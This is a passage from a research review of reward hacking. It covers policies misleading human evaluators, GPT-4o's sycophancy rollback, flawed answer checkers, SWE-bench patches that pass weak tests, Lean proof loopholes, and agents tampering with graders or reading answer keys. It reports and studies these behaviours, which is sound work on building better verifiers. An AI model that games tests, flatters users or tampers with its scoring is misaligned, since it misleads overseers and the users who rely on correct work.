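Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The false positive rates cover only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates are for the same problems. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

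The trained policies argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. In a control run that rewarded actual correctness, the policies became more accurate, and evaluators' false positive rate rose much less.

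Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the reading results. They found that the experiment's code cut each story to about 480 tokens, although the stories averaged around 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't give the policy enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The policy could therefore earn a higher reward almost only by making its argument more persuasive.

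In a rerun of the original set-up with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer policy that could handle longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer policy and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so the original result also depended on something other than the missing text.

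*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They argue that developers with less computing power commonly shorten inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long documents. The critics object that the 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

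The critics are right that these numbers don't measure how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The experiment still shows what can happen when nobody involved in training can check the facts, which might become normal once AI systems do work their supervisors can't follow. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

The programming result has held up better. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But because the reward came from unit tests, the strongest part of the study is evidence of problems with thin test suites, not with learned judges.

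### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure in a released product also involved people's approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

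OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response.

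OpenAI's explanation of why the model became sycophantic is an inference. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gives no measurements of sycophancy with and without the new reward, and it doesn't say how it turned the ratings into a reward or how much weight they had.

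The case is therefore weak evidence about the errors of learned judges. The reward may have predicted users' ratings accurately, in which case the mistake was treating those ratings as the objective. The case is better evidence that a check can fail when it uses the same measure as training. OpenAI's A/B tests also look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn them would do well in the tests too. The testers who noticed something wrong were not using those ratings.

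### Learned rewards at DeepSeek

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and this decision is often cited as evidence that such models fail under heavy optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives reward hacking as one reason and adds that retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. The paper presents the hacking as an observation, without figures, so the decision shows what experienced developers believed but not how quickly a learned judge would have failed on those tasks.

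The team did use learned rewards for general tasks. Its helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies labelled by another model, DeepSeek-V3, and the team kept preferred and rejected replies at similar lengths to avoid rewarding length. A separate model scored safety. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". For tasks such as writing, where it couldn't build a reliable reward, it relied on supervised data from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

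That final stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while its mathematics and programming scores mostly changed little. A short period of training against a learned reward can therefore bring large gains on chat benchmarks that, like these two, use a language model as the judge. DeepSeek-V3 had also labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of the improvement could be a closer fit to what such judges prefer.

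## How test suites, answer checkers and proof checkers fail

The mechanical verifiers that DeepSeek preferred for reasoning tasks contain no learned model that a policy could exploit, but they are still proxies for what developers want. Researchers have measured how often answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers are wrong and, in a few cases, how those errors affect training.

### Answer checkers reject correct answers

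*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. If a policy gives 100 correct answers and the checker accepts 88 of them and one wrong answer, recall is 0.88 and precision is 88/89, or about 0.99.

Huang and colleagues measured both for three widely used rule-based checkers, on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision was at least 0.98 everywhere, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. Recall depended on the problems:

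| Checker | Recall, MATH | Recall, Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues think this is because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers, which the rules handle worst. A fixed answer checker can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, but the added errors are rejections of correct answers, for which the policy gets no reward.

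These rejections still hurt training. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Training ended at a score of 54.5 with the errors corrected, compared with 51.8 otherwise.

Many of the errors come from how developers configure a checker. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection was an error. A string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The library Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions instead of the typesetting language LaTeX. The two configurations disagreed on half of the answers.

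Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default settings. Models don't produce all of these variants equally often, so the percentages are better for comparing configurations than for estimating how many correct answers the checker would reject during training. The differences between configurations mean that two papers can report different accuracies for the same model just because their checker settings differ.

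Xin also found a false positive with an exact threshold. One checker tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn, and its numeric step accepts an answer a for a reference b if

|a − b| / |b| ≤ 0.0001

An answer that is off by one meets this condition whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. In the tests, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below that size and accepted every one when it was above. The other three configurations accepted none. The average false positive rate for such answers was 16%, which does not show this dependence on size. On problems with large answers, a policy would gain no reward by correcting a counting error of one. The arithmetic policies similarly stopped improving when the checker accepted near misses.

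A checker can also give wrong results when its answer key contains errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, are wrong.

### Test suites accept wrong programs

The best-studied test suites are those of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models write patches for real issues in open-source Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected for quality. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something those files don't cover.

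Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for such patches. Rajan gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and had it propose up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the developers' fix by running both on the same 6 to 12 extra inputs. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the fix.

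Other papers, including Gupta and Joshi's survey, cite 28.5% from an earlier version of this audit. That version counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the only passing patches turned out to be the correct fix.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. With a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it averaged 57.8% over three runs. The average was 32.0% when this model saw none of the developers' fix, which is closer to the position of a policy in training. A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, and counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the 32.0% to 10.2%.

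An attack shows which patches a test suite will accept, but a policy may rarely write patches like the attack's in ordinary attempts at the task. Rajan therefore also examined patches from public training data and a leaderboard that had already passed the tests, and used language models to judge whether those that differed from the reference were wrong.

| What Rajan examined | Wrong patches that passed |
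|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2, under attack | On 23 of 100 tasks |
| DeepSWE, under attack | On 9 of 112 tasks |
| Training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B | 6.9% of 873 patches |
| Training data of R2EGym-32B | 5.4% of 485 patches |
| Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set | 2.3% of 384 patches |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, five top models | 0.9% of 1,344 patches |

SWE-bench Pro V2 did badly even though its maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it. One patch it accepted was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from patches presented as examples of good work, including one that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers.

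No person checked these verdicts, and the rates depend on which model did the reviewing. For the 6.9% figure, a second model agreed with 56 of the first model's 60 "wrong" verdicts and added 32 more, so the plausible range is 6.4% to 10.5%.

Other methods give much higher estimates. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generated stronger tests for half of SWE-bench Verified and reran the patches of the top 30 systems. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. On DeepSWE, another method, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs, compared with Rajan's 0.9%. Rajan counts a patch only if it fails on a stated requirement and three model verdicts agree that it is wrong, and describes the result as a lower bound. The true share of wrong patches remains uncertain because the estimates differ so much.

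Adding tests can also make a suite reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of the existing tests for 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### Training against leaky tests

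In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang tested what happens when a policy trains on a suite that accepts wrong programs, which these audits don't show. Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 250 problems with the original tests as the reward, and another copy with the additional tests instead. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps.

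The policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. They scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 problems that neither group had trained on, which were graded with the additional tests. Zhang had decided in advance to call the harm small if it was under 1.5 points, and the upper confidence bound was 0.75 points.

The result is reassuring, but less so than the two headline numbers suggest. Both versions improved by only about 2 points over the starting policy, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain from training. The experiment also didn't test a larger policy or a much longer run, although false positives still hadn't grown after 800 steps.

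Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the policy already made and taught it no new ones. Wrongly accepted programs already received their usual share of the reward in the first few steps. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs on most of the problems where these errors persisted. On the problem with the most such errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs differed from one another, so there was no single trick that could spread.

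Since GRPO reinforces all the accepted outputs in a group equally, it also did little to push the policy towards the bugs. Training favours wrong programs as a class only when every accepted program in the group is wrong. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, across this model and two others from different families.

A simple check before training can identify the affected problems. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of reward that later went to wrongly accepted programs. On problems the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

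### A logic checker with a single trick

The outcome is different when one shortcut works on every problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains, some travelling east and some west. The policy sees a description of each train's cars and must write a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule and checks whether it gives every train the right direction.

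A policy can satisfy this checker without finding a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and run the same answer again. A real rule still works because the colours and shapes haven't changed, but a list of names fails.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model were trained for about 500 steps, one against the ordinary checker and one against the checker with renaming. With the ordinary checker, the training reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end, on a scale with a maximum of 10. When the checker used renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

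The ordinary checker has no learned component and makes no random errors, yet its proxy gap opened within a few hundred steps. True performance stalled but didn't fall, so this isn't overoptimisation in the strict sense. The experiment included only one run per checker, on one kind of puzzle.

Some released models used the same shortcut. Out of 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano used it on 368 and the larger GPT-5 on 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Helff and colleagues attribute the pattern to training with verifiable rewards, but they could only presume how OpenAI trained these models, which differ in many other ways. The Olmo models allow a cleaner comparison because their training is public. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never used the shortcut, while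 Olmo 3.1, which was trained with verifiable rewards for longer, used it 13 times.

Not every custom checker has a flaw like this. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a policy to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, with a separate checking program for each claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these programs, so errors would not have been surprising. One of the researchers checked 177 of the policy's outputs by hand, including 101 that the programs had accepted, and found no faulty programs or reward hacking. A sample of that size could still have missed a flaw that caused up to 3% of acceptances. Counterexamples are also unusually safe to check, because a program can often test directly whether they have the required properties.

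### Proof checkers and the meaning of a statement

A formal verifier's guarantee is much stronger than a test suite's, because a proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of. The weak point is the translation of the original problem into Lean, because Lean's kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks of formal mathematics, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. The automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a statement might be faulty, and many refer to copies of the same problem in different versions. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong. Half of those cases are uses of unproved assumptions in one benchmark, so the totals are a poor measure of how common mistranslations are.

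One mistranslated problem from the CombiBench benchmark concerns an infinite word, made of the letters a and b, that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. But zero is smaller than N. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean every word has period zero and the assumption can never be true.

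Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem can be proved just by showing that its assumptions contradict each other. Mathematicians call such a statement *vacuous*. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not answer the original problem. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

Other mistranslations make a true claim impossible to prove. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark asks for a proof that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. This is true, because b = a + 2 always works. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, for which Lean defines any subtraction with a negative result as 0. At b = 3, the second expression should be 9 − 12 + 5 = 2, but Lean computes 0 + 5 = 5. The first expression equals 2 when a = 1, but no b makes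 the second equal 2 in Lean, so the formal claim is false.

The two kinds of error push benchmark scores in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that their software had proved to be faulty. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the original versions. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many faulty statements were too weak, and repairing them lowered the models' scores.

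A formal statement can be weaker than the problem it is meant to express, and this can go unnoticed until a machine finds an easy proof. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Problem 124 on a public list of Paul Erdős's open problems. People noticed that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended only because the proof was trivial.

A bad formal statement should usually harm training only on that problem. The policy can't edit the statement, and if its attempts all succeed or all fail, the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. This protection is weaker when a model also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a policy's answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, far more than with an ordinary answer checker.

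The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let one proof-search command make an incomplete proof look successful even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such models "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, since the model may have found the bug by chance, without training having reinforced its use. In Rajan's audit, an attacking model also got a Lean proof accepted by switching off the kernel's check.

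### Agents that can reach the grader

The verifiers described so far check the output that a policy submits. An agent that runs commands on a computer may also be able to change the tests, read the expected answers or alter the program that records the score, and more thorough tests would not prevent this.

Gupta and Joshi summarise two training studies in which the model being trained could overwrite its own evaluation. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such tampering. Two of the six then began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models discovered tampering on their own, and their performance stalled. At its peak, tampering appeared in 80% to 90% of outputs.

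Wu and Tang observed a rebound, in which the policy's early attempts to tamper failed and it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its outputs and solving 1.2% of the problems. The rebound happened most readily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward, which fits the finding that policies exploited judges on hard problems but not easy ones.

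Both studies deliberately left the evaluation open to tampering, and most of Khalifa's models never tampered with it. But ordinary training environments also have flaws that a model could exploit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run whose developers audited their environments beforehand and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training. One public environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left reference solutions where the agent could read them.

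Released models vary widely in how often they use such openings. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark of 13 frontier models working with software tools, in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to more than 10%. Securing the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the success rate, so the models hadn't needed the exploits to do well in that benchmark.

An agent can also look for information about its grader without altering anything. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had looked for information on how they were scored. Knowing how it is scored would help a policy exploit a test suite as much as a learned judge.

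*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a recent report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would reduce tampering and deliberate shortcuts, but it would not stop wrong programs like those in Zhang's experiment from passing. Those programs showed no signs of cheating and passed only because the tests were too weak to catch their bugs.

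## Why learned judges usually fail sooner

Mechanical verifiers such as test suites, answer checkers and formal statements also contain errors, so errors alone can't explain why policies usually learn to exploit learned judges sooner. Researchers have proposed six more specific reasons. Each has some evidence, but several also apply to mechanical verifiers. A small calculation helps weigh these reasons by showing which errors cause the harm.

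### Two imperfect graders on one hard prompt

Suppose a policy answers a hard prompt correctly 0.1% of the time, and a judge accepts those answers. The judge also wrongly accepts another 0.5% of outputs, such as confident solutions that skip the difficult step. It correctly rejects the remaining 99.4%, so its verdict is right for 99.5% of outputs.

We can model training by multiplying the probability of each output by exp(reward × t) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here t is the optimisation pressure, and the formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Accepted outputs have a reward of 1 and rejected outputs have a reward of 0. The judge accepts both correct outputs and exploits, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and exploits remain five times as likely as correct outputs. Once the probability of rejected outputs is negligible, the policy is correct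 about 17% of the time and exploits the judge the other 83%.

If we replace the judge with a checker that gives the wrong verdict at random 5% of the time, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one receives 0.05. The ratio of correct to wrong outputs therefore grows by a factor of exp(0.9t), without limit.

| Pressure t | Correct, with the judge | Exploits, with the judge | Correct, with the noisy checker | Correct, with a perfect checker |
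|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 39.4% | 8.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 82.7% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| 15 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The noisy checker makes ten times as many errors as the judge and has a lower J (0.90 against 0.995), but it only slows training.

This depends on the checker making errors independently each time it grades. If it always accepted the same 5% of wrong outputs and rejected the same 5% of correct ones, and the policy could learn which outputs these were, the policy would end at 2% correct. Most of a learned judge's errors are repeatable in this way because it gives similar outputs similar scores. The calculation also applies to checkers that aren't trained models. A test suite that always accepted the same 0.5% of wrong outputs would leave the policy at 17% correct.

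The difficulty of the problems also matters. If the policy had started at 50% correct, the same exploit would have left it at 99%. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges on hard problems but not on easy ones.

Accuracy still rises in this example, from 0.1% to 17%, so a proxy gap appears without overoptimisation. Accuracy falls only if the judge scores exploits above correct outputs. If it scores exploits at 1 and correct outputs at 0.9, accuracy peaks at 8% near t = 7.5 and then declines towards zero.

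### The policy's outputs move away from the judge's data

A reward model learns from outputs collected before the policy is trained, but the policy's outputs change during training. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute the overoptimisation of fixed reward models to this shift. Their method, PRIME, keeps retraining a process reward model on the policy's newest solutions, which are labelled by checking them against an answer key or tests. Gupta and Joshi cite the project's finding that a fixed process reward model became less accurate as training continued.

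Prompted judges can also become less accurate when a different model writes the solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then grade one another's solutions without seeing the answers. On mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, they used problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions.

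Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' work. Graders usually recognised correct solutions, whichever model wrote them. A grader that accepted every correct solution and 83% of wrong ones would have a J of 0.17, a positive but weak signal.

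None of these models had trained against a grader, so the drop from 68% to 17% measures how much harder a better model's mistakes are to find, not exploitation of the grader. Mistakes probably also become harder to find as a single policy improves during training, but comparing different models can't establish that.

The shift also can't explain every failure. Wang used general-purpose models as judges and fitted only the scale of their scores to the policies' outputs. These judges already accepted many wrong solutions before training began, and training made such solutions more common. Answer checkers also become less accurate as the models they check get stronger, but this is because they reject more correct answers, which a policy can't exploit.

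### Judges reward features that are cheap to change

In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compressed version of what people want. The true objective depends on many features of an output, such as accuracy, tone and safety. A judge reduces these to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Length, polite phrasing and neat formatting tend to affect that score because they were correlated with approval in the judge's data. A policy can change them much more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

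Huang and colleagues gave judges the reference answers to 471 problems and tested them on 13 kinds of worthless answer. One kind opened with an assurance, such as a claim to know that the answer was correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 22% of these, and 35% after it was fine-tuned for verification. Size alone did not prevent these errors. Averaged over all 13 kinds, a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers, but the version specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

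Policies do find such features in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as a correct solution.

But not every exploit is superficial. In one of Wang's pairings, the wrong solutions that fooled the judge were ordinary ones, averaging 186 tokens compared with 183 for those that didn't.

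An answer checker that looks only at the final number discards more information than almost any judge, yet policies have rarely exploited one. How hard it is to reach a wrongly accepted output explains this better than compression alone, which would predict the opposite. To pass an answer checker without solving the problem, the policy has to guess the number, whereas it can easily adopt a confident tone that a learned judge may reward.

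Some learned verifiers are hard to fool with superficial features. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of worthless answers of each main type. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer can steer a judge's reasoning as the judge writes it, and because training only on verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. But giving a direct verdict isn't enough to protect a judge, since Wang's judges answered in one word and policies fooled all of them. Unlike xVerify, those judges had no reference answer.

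### Judges read the work without running it

A unit test runs a program, while a judge usually only reads it. The judge that accepted 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 would have found the error if it had added the numbers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites prompts and keeps the versions a judge scores highest. Judges rating code quality gave too much credit for tidy names, clear structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that would appear only when the code ran. This is one developer's experience with small test sets. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code repositories, and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the rest.

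The same systems also show a disadvantage of checking work by running it. Some agents scored 100% by reading answer keys stored in the test environment, when their true success rate was 68%. An agent that submits only text to a judge has no such files to read. Running a program also reveals only the defects that the tests cover.

Developers can let a learned judge execute code before it decides, so it doesn't have to work from text alone. Some failures also have nothing to do with execution, such as that of the fine-tuned verifier that accepted a single brace as an answer when it only had to compare that answer with the reference.

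### Graded scores give partial credit

A pass/fail verifier often gives the policy nothing to learn from. On the hard prompt above, the judge accepts 0.6% of outputs, so only 4.7% of groups of eight contain an accepted one. In the other groups every reward is zero, so every advantage is too. The policy can't learn a rare exploit until it happens to produce it, though the same is true of a rare correct answer.

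A graded judge ranks the eight outputs even when all of them are wrong, and GRPO then magnifies the differences by dividing them by the scores' standard deviation. If seven wrong solutions score 0.02 and the eighth scores 0.05, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only accepted solution would get under a pass/fail verifier. Many small gains in score can therefore move the policy towards an exploit that it would almost never have produced at the start of training.

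The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the arithmetic makes it seem. None of the experiments described so far tested it directly by training one policy on a judge's graded scores and another on the same scores cut off at a threshold. Pass/fail judges also fail. Gupta and Joshi report that when Li and colleagues trained against one, 5 of 10 runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed. Most of the false positives were empty outputs, which a policy can find by chance without partial credit to guide it.

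Partial credit can be harmless. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model only on groups of wrong solutions, and it did no visible damage, even though a graded score can mislead most there. Test suites can also give partial credit, by rewarding the share of tests a program passes.

### Judges make the same mistakes

Using several judges, so that an output has to fool most of them, works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. Each item had two sentences, and the judge had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

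Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes, however many there are.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but with independent errors the expected number is less than one. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected accuracy, even with access to the correct labels.

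Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and the nine judges aren't clearly wrong when they side with a large human minority. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies.

Shared errors matter because a policy that has learned to fool one judge may already fool the others, though they don't make any single judge fail sooner. Wang checked this by giving a Llama judge solutions that had fooled Qwen judges. Solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama. Those that had fooled the two larger ones sometimes fooled it, with a fooled fraction of 0.07 to 0.36, though this includes some correct answers that the scoring program had misread. A second judge may help more than Kohli's figures suggest, because training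 selects for the errors of one particular judge, and Kohli's judges all graded fixed texts that nobody had optimised against them.

### Flaws in a judge are hard to locate

When a mechanical verifier accepts bad work, a developer can often find the reason and remove it. Helff and colleagues closed the loophole in their logic checker by renaming the trains. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's programming experiment would remove about half of the reward that went to wrong programs. A learned judge has no faulty line to correct, because its verdict depends on a very large number of weights, and changing them to fix one mistake can alter verdicts on unrelated outputs.

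Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric six times to bring its ratings of code quality closer to the reference ratings. The gains soon levelled off, and the only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote the parts of its answer. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, blocking one exploit sometimes only briefly delayed the next.

Mechanical repairs are not always easy either. SWE-bench Pro V2 still accepted wrong patches after hundreds of hours of repairs. A mechanical flaw can also go unnoticed for a long time, because every component does what its developer wrote it to do. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the optimising model replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings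 were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the placeholder. Anyone who read the winning prompt would have seen the problem at once.

This explanation is about repair, so it does little to explain how soon a policy first exploits a scorer. It matters more over several training runs, because test suites can improve from one run to the next, while each new version of a judge may have new flaws.

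### When divergence began

If learned judges fail sooner, the training studies should show it, but some found no failure. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, found none when it trained a policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps against a judge adjusted to output its confidence level. The table lists this run and the others for which we know when failure began, or that none occurred during training.

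| Scorer | Sign of divergence | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judges without reference answers (Wang) | Fooled fraction reaches 0.3 | 13–49 |
| The same judges | Fooled fraction reaches 0.5 | 19–192 |
| Pass/fail judge (Li and colleagues) | Collapse, mostly onto empty outputs | By about 170, in 5 of 10 runs |
| Rubric judge with an added bias (Wang, Hao and colleagues) | Biased score leaves the ordinary score | 68–478, in 6 of 8 runs |
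| Judge that reasons first (Raychev and colleagues) | Gold rating peaks | About 130 and 320, for two policy sizes |
| Fine-tuned verifier with reference answers (Huang and colleagues) | Reward leaves GPT-4o's assessment | About 200, 400 and 450, on three datasets |
| Logic checker (Helff and colleagues) | Score under renaming levels off | About 250 |
| Tests that the policy can overwrite (Khalifa and colleagues) | Tampering begins | Within 100, in 2 of 6 models that had seen examples |
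| Incomplete unit tests (Zhang) | No growth in false positives | None in 800 |
| xVerify with reference answers (Huang and colleagues) | No divergence | None in the whole run |
| Calibrated judge (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*) | No divergence | None in 100 |

These results can't be read as a ranking, with Wang's judges at the bottom and unit tests at the top, because the amount of optimisation in a training step varies between experiments. Wang's policies produced 64 solutions per step and the policy in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* produced 256, so 49 steps in Wang's experiments involve about 3,100 solutions, while 100 steps in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* involve 25,600. Learning rates, policies and tasks also differ.

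The definition of when exploitation starts can matter as much as the scorer. With the smaller policy, Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 after about 49 steps and 0.5 after about 192, so the same runs could appear near either end of the table. Training can also still be useful after exploitation starts. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the training samples peaked. Other rows in the table depend on help the policy wouldn't normally get, such as a bias that researchers added to the judge or examples of tampering.

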